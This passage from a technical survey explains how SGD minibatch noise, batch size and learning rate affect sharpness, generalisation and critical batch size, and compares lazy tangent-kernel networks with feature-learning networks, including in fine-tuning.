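The low regime partly reflects how short those runs were. With plain SGD at η = 10⁻⁷, 200,000 steps cover a training time of only 0.02. In this experiment the sharpness dipped and then rose along the gradient flow path, so a run that stops early ends during the dip. The regime a run falls in therefore depends on the number of steps as well as the learning rate.

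### How minibatches change the limit

Under SGD, the full-batch sharpness usually levels off below 2/η, and smaller batches lower that level. In *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, Andreyev and Beneventano (2024) identify a different quantity, which they call *Batch Sharpness*, that does settle at 2/η. It is the curvature of each batch's loss along that batch's gradient, averaged over batches and weighted by squared gradient length.

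In the earlier one-weight network with inputs 1 and 2, the two examples have curvatures of 1 and 4, so the full-batch sharpness is 2.5. At a distance δ from the solution, their gradients are δ and 4δ. Batch Sharpness weights the curvatures by the squared gradients, in the ratio 1 to 16, so for B = 1 it is (1 × 1 + 16 × 4)/17 = 3.8. The full-batch limit on η is 0.8, but above 0.52 an SGD step on average raises the loss on the batch it used.

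In a fully connected network trained on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images, Batch Sharpness rose to 2/η and stayed near that value for all the batch sizes and learning rates shown. The same happened with other architectures, a larger training set and a dataset of house numbers. Sometimes a series of unusually sharp batches set off a catapult, after which Batch Sharpness rose back to 2/η.

Noise alone makes the weights jitter, so oscillation doesn't prove that SGD has reached this limit. The weights jitter on the earlier noisy parabola with curvature 1 and η = 0.1, even though Batch Sharpness is 1, far below 2/η = 20. To distinguish the two cases, Andreyev and Beneventano raised the learning rate or cut the batch size in the middle of training. This caused a catapult if Batch Sharpness had already reached 2/η, and otherwise only made the jitter larger.

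Full-batch descent with added noise behaves differently from minibatch SGD, because sampling a minibatch changes the curvature as well as the gradient. In the network with inputs 1 and 2, adding noise of a fixed size to the full gradient leaves the stability limit on the learning rate at 0.8, however strong the noise is. With minibatches of one example, the mean squared error grows at learning rates above 0.59.

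Noise that imitates minibatches more closely, with the same variance as the minibatch gradient at every point, gives the one-weight network the same limit of 0.59. In a large network, matching the noise this way would require a covariance for every pair of weights, updated at every step. The SDE also uses the matching covariance, but it ignores the finite step size and predicts that the one-weight network is stable up to η = 2.2.

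## Accuracy with and without minibatch noise

Replacing minibatches with the full training set removes the noise and may also change which solution a network reaches and how well that solution predicts. Experiments on this compare small batches with large ones, and their results depend on whether the runs have equal *epochs* (passes through the training set) or equal steps. With equal epochs, all runs process the same number of examples, but a run with batches ten times larger takes a tenth of the steps. With equal steps, that run uses ten times the computation.

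### Equal epochs and equal steps

Smith et al. (2020) made both comparisons with a Wide-ResNet on CIFAR-10, tuning the learning rate for each batch size. With 200 epochs per run and no momentum, test accuracy was the same for all batch sizes up to about 512 and fell beyond that. The best learning rate grew in proportion to the batch size up to the same point, then stayed constant. They call the small-batch regime *noise-dominated*, because noise determines the best learning rate, and the large-batch regime *curvature-dominated*, because the stability limit determines it. Momentum improved accuracy only in the curvature-dominated regime.

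This comparison cannot show that noise helps, because the runs with very large batches took few steps and also fitted the training data worse. With the same number of steps for every batch size, and with momentum, the results were:

| Batch size | Test accuracy | Final training loss |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 93.5% | 0.232 |
| 2,048 | 94.9% | 0.058 |
| 8,192 | 94.6% | 0.017 |
| 16,384 | 92.5% | 0.019 |
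| 32,768 | 89.9% | 0.039 |

Larger batches improved both columns up to a batch size of 2,048. Batches of 32,768 reached a lower training loss than batches of 2,048, but their test accuracy was five points lower, so a poor fit to the training data cannot explain the gap.

The benefit seems to come from early in training. When Smith and colleagues lengthened training from 50 to 6,400 epochs at a batch size of 64, the learning rate that gave the lowest training loss fell by a factor of 16, while the one that gave the highest test accuracy only halved. When they tuned the initial and final learning rates separately, the best initial rate for test accuracy stayed the same from 400 epochs upwards, while the best final rate fell quickly. But at a fixed batch size, a higher learning rate increases both step length and noise, and this experiment doesn't separate their effects.

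### Training an image classifier with full batches

Geiping and colleagues then tried to recover the lost accuracy by changing the rest of the training recipe, which people had tuned for small batches over many years. They trained a ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with random flips and crops of the images:

| Training | Epochs | Steps | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, batches of 128 | 300 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
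| Full batch, same recipe | 300 | 300 | 75.42% |
| Full batch, longer training | 3,000 | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| The same with gradient clipping | 3,000 | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| The same with a gradient penalty, blocks of 128 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 95.54% |
| The same with a gradient penalty, blocks of 32 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 95.68% |

The longer runs also used a higher learning rate, which rose to 0.4 over the first 400 steps. They were unstable, with spikes in the loss like those at the edge of stability. Gradient *clipping*, which shortens any gradient longer than 0.25, limited the length of each step. Together, longer training and clipping recovered 18 of the 20 lost points and brought the training loss close to that of SGD. Most of the original gap therefore came from poor optimisation, and only the last two points reflected a difference in generalisation at similar training loss.

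The gradient penalty closed the remaining gap. This penalty is a term added to the loss, proportional to the average squared length of the gradients on fixed blocks of the training set. With it, doubling the learning rate also helped, although it slightly hurt otherwise. Adding the same penalty to SGD made little difference (95.81%), as we would expect if SGD already has a similar effect. Adding random noise to the full-batch gradient did not work. With the original 300-epoch recipe, accuracy was 79% with noise proportional to the gradient and 61% with noise of a fixed size.

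The random flips and crops still made the gradient vary from step to step, so Geiping and colleagues generated ten altered copies of each image in advance and kept them fixed. Full-batch training then reached 95.11%, compared with 95.20% for SGD on the same images. Without altered images, full-batch training reached 89.17%, while SGD reached 84.32% with its usual settings and 90.07% after retuning. The full-batch recipe also matched or beat SGD on a ResNet-50, a ResNet-152 and a DenseNet-121, and came within about half a percentage point of it on a VGG-16.

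So minibatch noise isn't necessary for high accuracy on CIFAR-10, but replacing it took about 20 times as much computation as SGD. The full-batch runs took ten times as many epochs, and the penalty doubled the number of gradient computations.

### What the gradient penalty replaces

The penalty comes from an analysis of steps of finite length. On the parabola ½w² with η = 0.1, a gradient descent step multiplies w by 0.9, while gradient flow over the same time multiplies it by e^(−0.1) = 0.905. Gradient descent therefore behaves like gradient flow on a slightly steeper loss,

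L + (η/4)‖∇L‖²

On the parabola the extra term raises the curvature from 1 to 1.05, and e^(−0.105) is 0.9003, much closer to 0.9.

Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, extended this to SGD that uses each example exactly once per epoch. They prove that the weights after one epoch, averaged over all orders of the batches, stay close to gradient flow on the loss plus η/4 times the average squared length of the minibatch gradients. For a training set much larger than the batch, and averaging over the choice of batches too, this modified loss is

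L + (η/4)‖∇L‖² + (η/4B) Γ

where Γ is the average squared distance between the gradient of one example and the full gradient. Full-batch descent lacks the last term. It is proportional to the temperature η/B and pushes the weights towards places where the examples agree about which way to move. This is an example of *implicit regularisation*, a preference for some solutions that comes from the training method and not from the loss. Geiping and colleagues' penalty puts the missing term back explicitly.

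SGD is also less noisy when it uses each example once per epoch than when it draws examples independently. The gradient errors of the batches in one epoch add up to zero, apart from corrections of order η² that arise because the weights change between batches.

To test the theory, Smith, Dherin and colleagues trained a small Wide-ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 6,400 epochs with batches of 32. Test accuracy was best at a learning rate of 1/64, which was 16 times the best rate for training accuracy. They then added the penalty explicitly to the loss and trained with a learning rate of only 1/512. Test accuracy improved, and was highest when the penalty's strength was also 1/64. With the penalty, the same learning rate was best for both training and test accuracy, so the penalty accounts for much of the advantage of large learning rates in this network.

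The proof assumes that nη/B is small, but it was about 24 at the best settings in this experiment. The agreement is therefore encouraging, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

Every example gradient is zero at a zero-loss solution, so the modified loss can only affect which of these solutions a run reaches. In the earlier two-weight network with output ab and target 1, gradient flow from (2, 0) ends at a point with sharpness 4.47, while gradient descent with η = 0.2 ends at one with sharpness 4.32. The difference arises in the first few steps, when the residual is still large. With only one training example there is no minibatch noise, so the difference comes entirely from the finite step size.

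### Minima that exist only in the training set

A second argument for noise compares SGD to the *bootstrap*, a statistical method that recomputes a result on random resamples of the data to estimate how much it depends on the particular sample. Lan, Schäfer and Liu (2025), in *A Bootstrap Perspective on Stochastic Gradient Descent*, argue that the variation between minibatch gradients provides similar information, and that SGD tends to avoid solutions that depend heavily on a few examples.

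They illustrate this with 30 functions of two variables, each with a minimum at (7, 7) and one other minimum or maximum elsewhere. A training set consists of 30 random draws from these functions, with repeats allowed, and the training loss is their average. By chance, this loss can have a *spurious minimum*, which is much shallower or absent in the average of the original 30. In one case, the spurious minimum was deeper and wider than the one at (7, 7), yet SGD still settled at (7, 7). The functions' slopes cancel only on average at the spurious minimum, so minibatches keep pushing the weights around. The noise fades at (7, 7) because every function has a minimum there.

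Over 100 starting points, SGD had an average test loss of 5.3, compared with about 14 for full-batch descent and about 11 for full-batch descent with noise of a fixed size. As in the experiments of Geiping and colleagues, noise unrelated to the data was a poor substitute for minibatch noise. However, Lan and colleagues show a starting point from which SGD ended at a poor solution.

It's less clear how far this carries over to overparameterised networks. Minibatch noise also vanishes at solutions that fit every example but predict badly, so any benefit from the noise has to come earlier in training. Lan and colleagues tested penalties based on gradient variation on a small sparse regression problem and a convolutional network for images of clothing. The penalties lowered SGD's test loss in both, but the experiments didn't compare SGD with full-batch descent.

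### Quadratic problems, where noise cannot help

Paquette, Paquette and colleagues prove in *Implicit Regularization or Implicit Conditioning?* (2022) that SGD noise never improves the test loss in large problems where the model is linear in its weights and trained on squared loss. They describe SGD by an SDE whose average path is gradient flow. Since the test loss is convex, its average over many noisy runs is at least the test loss at the average of their weights. Noise therefore adds to the test loss of gradient flow, and if gradient flow overfits, so does SGD.

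With a constant learning rate, the test loss added by minibatch noise settles at a value proportional to the learning rate and to the final training loss, so it is zero if the model fits its training data exactly. This result applies to lazy networks trained with squared loss, so any accuracy benefit from noise in a neural network must come from feature learning or a different loss.

SGD's advantage in these problems is speed, as in Ma and colleagues' analysis. Paquette and colleagues calculated that, on real image datasets, SGD was mostly faster than even full-batch descent with momentum.

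### Repeated and fresh data

The image experiments so far pass through a fixed training set many times. Vyas and colleagues compared this with training in which nearly every example is new. They used CIFAR-5m (5 million synthetic images in the style of CIFAR-10), ImageNet photographs and C4, a collection of web text. For the repeated-data runs they took small subsets, such as 50,000 images from CIFAR-5m and about 100 million tokens (the pieces of words that a language model reads) from C4. ImageNet is too small for a long single pass, so its "fresh" runs made ten passes with randomly altered images.

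With repeated data, large-batch runs led at first but levelled off at a higher test loss than small-batch runs. With fresh data, large-batch runs stayed ahead at every step.

Experiments tested whether noise had led to a different kind of solution by raising the batch size partway through single-pass runs. A GPT-2 model on C4 switched from batches of 64 to 512 after 2,880 steps. Its loss dropped sharply and then followed, with a delay, the curve of a model that had used 512 throughout. After the switch, the predictions of a formerly noisy network differed from those of a low-noise network at the same loss about as much as the predictions of two low-noise networks with different random starts differed from each other.

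The two settings could differ because removing the noise leaves the gradient of a different loss in each. With fresh data, averaging over all possible batches gives the gradient of the expected loss on new examples, which is the quantity we care about. With a fixed training set, it gives the gradient of the training loss. Many networks can reach zero training loss and still predict differently on new inputs, so noise can affect which of them training finds.

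This doesn't prove that noise is useless on fresh data, since the loss is still non-convex and SGD could in principle reach a different solution. Vyas and colleagues also found that weight decay, another form of regularisation, can help in a single pass. Their conclusion about noise therefore depends on the experiments.

### Progress per step and per example

Large language models usually see most of their data only once, so the main practical question is how much computation a given loss requires. A simple calculation shows why counting steps and counting examples give opposite answers. Suppose the loss has the same curvature h in every direction, and let G be the full gradient and Σ the covariance of the example gradients. An SGD step then lowers the expected loss by

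η‖G‖² − ½η²h(‖G‖² + tr Σ/B)

where tr Σ is the sum of the variances. With the best learning rate, the improvement is proportional to B/(B + S), where S = tr Σ/‖G‖² is the *gradient noise scale*. A larger batch therefore always improves a step, but the progress per example, which is proportional to 1/(B + S), always falls. Past a batch size of about S the improvement is no longer worth its cost, as with the critical batch size of Ma and colleagues.

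Experiments with language models fit this pattern. In *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 30 million weights on 600 million tokens, tuning SGD, Adam and two other optimisers separately at each batch size from 1 to 4,096. All four optimisers reached their lowest loss at the smallest batch size, and the gaps between the optimisers widened as batches grew. This doesn't contradict Vyas and colleagues, who compared runs at equal numbers of steps. With equal tokens, a run with batches of one takes 4,096 times as many steps as one with batches of 4,096.

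Earlier studies had found that Adam works badly with small batches. Marek and colleagues attribute this to the setting β₂, which determines how long past squared gradients affect Adam's updates. They keep that duration constant in tokens instead of steps, so a β₂ of 0.95 at a batch size of 512 becomes 0.9999 at a batch size of 1. In a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights, the two batch sizes then reached a similar lowest loss, but training was much less sensitive to the other settings at batch size 1. Because tiny batches can leave a processor partly idle, Marek and colleagues recommend the smallest batch that keeps it fully busy.

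### How large a batch language models can use

Developers with thousands of processors want the largest batch that wastes no data. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, measured this limit for language models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights. Starting from saved checkpoints, they trained for another 2 billion tokens with different batch sizes to find the largest that didn't raise the loss by more than 0.01. The limit was close to zero at the start of training, rose quickly, and levelled off at around 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens each. The gradient noise scale underestimated it by several orders of magnitude. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) also treats the noise scale as only a rough guide, because the estimate assumes plain SGD and equal curvature in all directions.

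Merrill and colleagues then trained the smaller model with a batch size that doubled twice as the limit rose. This run needed 43% fewer steps than the original and reached a slightly lower loss. A theoretical explanation in *Why Does Adaptive Batching Help LLM Pretraining?* (2026) is that the variance of the gradients grows as the weights move away from their initial values, so small batches are enough early on and larger ones become useful later.

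Too large a batch reduces accuracy mainly through a few steep directions, according to *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026). In one experiment, increasing the batch size 16-fold partway through pretraining led to a higher loss than continuing with small batches. Keeping the small-batch updates in only the sharpest 0.001% of directions removed up to 59.5% of this gap over the next 8% of training, while keeping them in the same number of random directions barely helped. The best optimiser also changed with the batch size, even after extensive tuning, so a comparison at one batch size may not hold at another.

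The amount of noise during a run still matters for the final loss. In *OpenGNS* (2026), which covers vision, language and diffusion models, runs that reached similar validation losses with different batch sizes and learning rates also had similar temperatures throughout training. For the language and diffusion models, which used Adam, doubling the learning rate corresponded to quadrupling the batch size, whereas the linear scaling rule for SGD doubles both.

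Noise may also affect properties that the validation loss does not measure. Cattaneo and Shigida (2026), in *The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam*, predict that raising β₂ steers Adam towards flatter regions when batches are small and towards sharper ones when they are large. They expect the switch at a batch size of around twice the gradient noise scale. A language model with 280 million weights showed this reversal in a single pass over about 25 billion tokens. Flatness can matter after pretraining, because other studies link sharper solutions to larger drops in accuracy when the weights are stored at lower precision, and to more forgetting during later training. In a small transformer trained on repeated passes over its data until it overfitted, a larger β₂ mostly improved the best validation score with small batches and worsened it with large ones.

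## Accuracy of lazy networks compared with networks that learn features

A lazy network can train with or without minibatch noise, so the accuracy lost to laziness is a separate question from the benefit of noise. Chizat and colleagues measured this loss by making the same networks progressively lazier, first on artificial data and then, in experiments added in 2019, on photographs.

### A small network that learns from another

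In the artificial task, a "teacher" network with three ReLU hidden units labelled random points on a sphere in 100 dimensions. A "student" network of the same form but with 50 hidden units had to learn the labels from 1,000 examples. Larger initial weights made the student lazier and raised its test loss, which levelled off at the loss of the linear approximation. Chizat and colleagues also recorded the lowest test loss at any point in each run, to check that the lazy networks' higher loss was not just due to overfitting late in training.

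Similarly, the student's test loss increased with its number of hidden units m under the 1/√m scaling, which makes wide networks lazy. With the 1/m scaling, the loss stayed close to zero.

In another version of the task, the student trained on fresh examples at every step, so it had no training set to overfit. Students with small initial weights reached a low loss, while those with large initial weights stopped at a poor local minimum. At intermediate sizes, the loss was still falling slowly when the runs ended. Three of the student's 50 units would have been enough to match the teacher exactly, but they would have had to align with the teacher's directions, and lazy units barely change direction.

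### Image classifiers on CIFAR-10

Chizat and colleagues then trained VGG-11, a standard convolutional network, with output scales α from 1 to 10⁷. They subtracted the initial output, divided the squared loss by α² and trained for 70 epochs with batches of 128. Accuracy fell substantially as α grew, then plateaued. On the plateau, almost all the ReLU units were active for the same inputs as at the start of training.

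To try to improve the lazy networks' accuracy, they also widened VGG-11 eightfold and ResNet-18 sevenfold, tuned the learning rates and slightly enlarged the initial weights. The linearised networks in the table had α = 10⁷.

| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, standard | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| VGG-11, linearised | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| ResNet-18, standard | 99.4% | 91.0% |
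| ResNet-18, linearised | 55.0% | 56.7% |
| Fixed features from the scattering transform | – | 82.3% |
| Random features | – | 84.2% |

Both kinds of network used minibatches, so a lack of SGD noise cannot explain the gap of about 30 points. The last two rows show methods from earlier work that learn no representation, and these methods beat the linearised networks by more than 20 points. A fixed representation therefore doesn't have to perform this badly. The representations these two architectures have at random initial weights are particularly poor, or particularly hard to train on.

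### Why the linearised networks did not fit their training data

The linearised networks had far more weights than they needed, yet they misclassified about 40% of their training images. This is consistent with the theorem that a model with a large enough α fits its targets exponentially fast, because the rate can be very slow when the tangent kernel's smallest eigenvalue is tiny.

Chizat and colleagues computed the eigenvalues for VGG-11 on 500 images, which gives 5,000 outputs. The ten or so largest were about ten times larger than the next ones, and the rest fell off roughly as 1/i, where i is the position in the ranking. On this pattern the smallest eigenvalue is about 5,000 times smaller than the largest. Gradient descent would then need about 5,000 × ln(100), or 23,000 steps, to reduce the slowest part of the error a hundredfold. If the pattern continued to all 50,000 training images,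 it would need about two million. The actual runs took about 27,000 steps. Momentum speeds things up by a factor of ten at most, so these runs ended long before the theorem's guarantee could matter. (The table's networks used cross-entropy, which the theorem doesn't cover, but the runs with squared loss also ended far from zero loss for every α of 10 or more.)

Images made of random pixels gave a similar pattern of eigenvalues, so the poor conditioning seems to come more from the architecture than from similarities between photographs.

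Part of the 30-point gap reflects how slowly the linearised networks train rather than how well they would predict once they fitted the data. Chizat and colleagues mention a linearised convolutional network whose architecture avoids the conditioning problem. It reached a test accuracy of 77.4% without training on altered copies of the images. That is 16 points above the linearised VGG-11 but 12 points below the standard VGG-11, which did train on altered images.

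### Where kernels compete

Kernels do better on small datasets. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) cites experiments in which tangent kernels lagged behind on standard tasks but performed well with only hundreds of examples. The comparison also depends on architecture. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi, 2025) summarises a 2020 study in which Lee and colleagues found that tangent kernels often beat finite-width networks, but that ordinary convolutional networks usually beat the kernels.

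Whether a fixed kernel is good enough depends on how well it suits the task. Lavie and colleagues write that when the initial kernel is poorly aligned with the target, a kernel that adapts during training can need far fewer examples than a fixed one. Theoretical results for fully connected networks show how large this difference can be.

### Why a fixed kernel needs so many examples

Suppose the inputs x are random points on a sphere in d dimensions, and the target depends on only one direction, y = φ(w*·x), for a unit vector w* and a function φ of one variable. The tangent kernel of a wide, fully connected network depends only on the lengths of two inputs and the angle between them, so it favours no direction over any other.

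Take φ(z) = z² and d = 100. Written out, the target is a sum of products of inputs:

(w*·x)² = Σ wᵢwⱼ xᵢxⱼ

Kernel regression has to estimate a separate coefficient for each of the 5,050 different products xᵢxⱼ, because it cannot use the fact that all the coefficients come from 100 numbers wᵢ. With n examples, it can recover at most a fraction of about n/5,050 of the quadratic part. A network that can turn a hidden unit towards w* has to estimate only those 100 numbers.

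A polynomial of degree k in d variables has about dᵏ/k! coefficients. Misiakiewicz and Montanari present a theorem that makes this counting argument precise. If the number of samples n is much larger than d^ℓ but much smaller than d^(ℓ+1), kernel regression learns the best degree-ℓ polynomial approximation to the target and nothing more. No kernel that depends only on the angle between inputs can do better.

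The following table applies this to a target that is a single ReLU unit, φ(z) = max(z, 0), with d = 100. The last column is each degree's share of the target's variance.

| Degree | Coefficients to learn | Share of the target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 73% |
| 2 | about 5,000 | 23% |
| 3 | about 170,000 | 0% |
| 4 | about 4.4 million | 2% |

The teacher–student task of Chizat and colleagues had 1,000 examples and 100 dimensions, so it falls between the first two rows. For a single ReLU teacher, a kernel could learn the linear part and about a fifth of the quadratic part, leaving at least 22% of the variance unexplained.

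Misiakiewicz and Montanari conclude that linearised networks cannot learn a single unit from any number of examples that grows as a power of d. This is true in the sense that the error does not go to zero as d grows, unless φ is a polynomial. But the remaining error can be small, and for the ReLU target it is about 3% once the quadratic part is learned. Linearised networks do much worse on φ(z) = z³ − 3z, which is purely of degree 3 in high dimensions, so a kernel learns almost nothing until it has on the order of 170,000 examples.

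Gradient descent on a network with one hidden unit needs only about d log d examples, or 460 for d = 100, ignoring constant factors. The theorem assumes that the target is a unit with the same activation function, and that this function is smooth, bounded and always increasing, like a sigmoid. So a single trained unit can learn a target that a very wide lazy network cannot. Extra width doesn't help the lazy network, because with one hidden layer its test error is already close to that of the infinite-width kernel once it has more weights than examples by a logarithmic factor. In a simulation by Misiakiewicz and Montanari with d = 20, the training error reached zero at about that point, while the test error levelled off at the kernel's. The 1/m scaling removes this limitation because it lets the units' weight vectors change direction.

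These results assume inputs spread evenly in all directions and a network without built-in structure. The numbers don't carry over to CIFAR-10, because photographs are not spread evenly and a convolutional network treats neighbouring pixels differently from distant ones. The results still show how much a kernel can gain from having the right structure built in.

### Fine-tuning pretrained models

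Fine-tuning means training a pretrained model a little further on a new task, often with few examples. Pretraining has already shaped the features, so the tangent kernel at the pretrained weights is not random. Malladi and colleagues built on a finding by Wei and colleagues that regression with this kernel came within six percentage points of the accuracy of fine-tuning on several image recognition tasks.

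Malladi and colleagues tested 14 language tasks. They define training as showing *kernel behaviour* if each step changes the output about as much as a linear approximation predicts and the gradient of the output stays close to its value before fine-tuning. They compared two ways of fine-tuning a model for tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive. Standard fine-tuning puts a new classifier on top of the model. Prompt-based fine-tuning adds a sentence with a blank, which the model fills with one of a few set words, such as "great" or "terrible".

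The kernel performed well only with a meaningful prompt, and then it could often also describe the path of fine-tuning. Their explanation is that a good prompt turns the task into filling in missing words, which the model already does, so its initial error is small. This fits the earlier criterion for laziness, since κ is proportional to the initial error. Their theory assumes that the pretrained model's error on the new task, before fine-tuning starts, goes to zero as the model gets wider, a condition that a new classifier with random weights cannot satisfy.

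Fine-tuning usually uses Adam, which the ordinary tangent kernel does not describe. Early in training, Adam moves every weight by about the same amount in the direction that lowers the loss. Malladi and colleagues therefore replaced one of the two gradients in the kernel by its signs:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(w₀, x) · sign(∇f(w₀, x′))

This holds only for the early phase, and they cite a result by Littwin and Yang that no kernel can describe later Adam training with large batches.

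Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) point out in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* that ordinary fine-tuning is not always lazy. They make it lazier by penalising the squared distance from the pretrained weights. With a penalty of strength s, their bound on the distance after training time t is proportional to (1 − e^(−st))/s, which never exceeds 1/s. Without the penalty, the bound grows in proportion to t. Their bound on the gap between the outputs of the model and its linear approximation still grows with t, so it guarantees little for long runs. Too strong a penalty also lowers performance. When the linear approximation was good, the kernel's eigenvalues correlated strongly with how well the model adapted, so they could help in choosing which layers to train.

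Some kinds of fine-tuning may also be lazier than others. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) compares supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can check. Reinforcement learning changed the models' internal features much less than supervised fine-tuning did. In a Qwen model with 3 billion weights, it also barely changed the tangent kernel on 256 examples, while supervised fine-tuning changed it more.

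Lazy training can work for fine-tuning because pretraining has already given the model useful features, so its success there does not suggest that it could replace pretraining. In the infinite-width limit of the tangent kernel, pretraining would be useless because representations stay frozen.

### A challenge to the idea that lazy networks have frozen features

St-Arnaud and colleagues dispute that lazy networks have frozen representations. They agree that each hidden unit changes less and less as a lazy network gets wider, but argue that the layer as a whole still changes. They trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on a sample of Wikipedia text and measured how far the activations of the last hidden layer moved:

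| Width | Distance moved by the layer | Largest change in one unit |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4.9 | 0.096 |
| 30,000 | 10.6 | 0.138 |

They also prove that the inner product between the layer's activations on two inputs changes during training, even as the layer's width goes to infinity.

An example shows why this does not contradict the usual conclusion. Take a layer of 10,000 units whose activations are all 1 and whose output weights are +1 or −1 at random. As calculated earlier for the 1/√m scaling, each activation has to move by only 0.01 to change the output by 1. Together, these changes move the activation vector a distance of 1, but its inner product with itself, initially 10,000, typically changes by at most about 3, or 0.03%. With a million units, the vector again moves a distance of 1, and the inner product changes by about 0.0003%. The claim that features stay frozen is about the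 inner product divided by the width, and the change in that quantity does go to zero as the width grows. St-Arnaud and colleagues do not divide the inner product by the width.

Their measurements do not fit the lazy limit well either. In that limit, tripling the width should leave the distance the layer moves about the same and shrink the change in each unit by a factor of about √3. In the table, the distance more than doubled and the largest change in one unit rose by 44%. So these networks may not have been in the lazy regime, and two widths are too few to show a trend. St-Arnaud and colleagues also say they keep the last hidden layer finite while the others become infinitely wide. A narrow layer can destroy near-linearity, so changing features in such a network don't show that features are learned when every hidden layer is infinitely wide.

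Their criticism of an earlier experiment is stronger. *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* showed that the representations of words in a lazy network with one hidden layer were useless for solving word analogies. St-Arnaud and colleagues object that this network had no nonlinear activation and gave each word its own input, so different words started with unrelated representations. With ReLU and a second hidden layer, the representations are correlated from the start. By their own formula, however, the correlation after the first ReLU layer is 1/π, about 0.32, for every pair of different words, so it contains no information about which words are alike.

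They also examine very deep networks, where the infinite-width kernel has a different weakness. As depth grows, the rescaled kernel approaches ¼ for any two different inputs, so it can no longer tell new inputs apart. They show that predictions can remain stable and informative if depth grows slowly enough with the size of the training set and training stops early. However, the kernel is still fixed before training, so it cannot adapt to the few directions that matter for a target.
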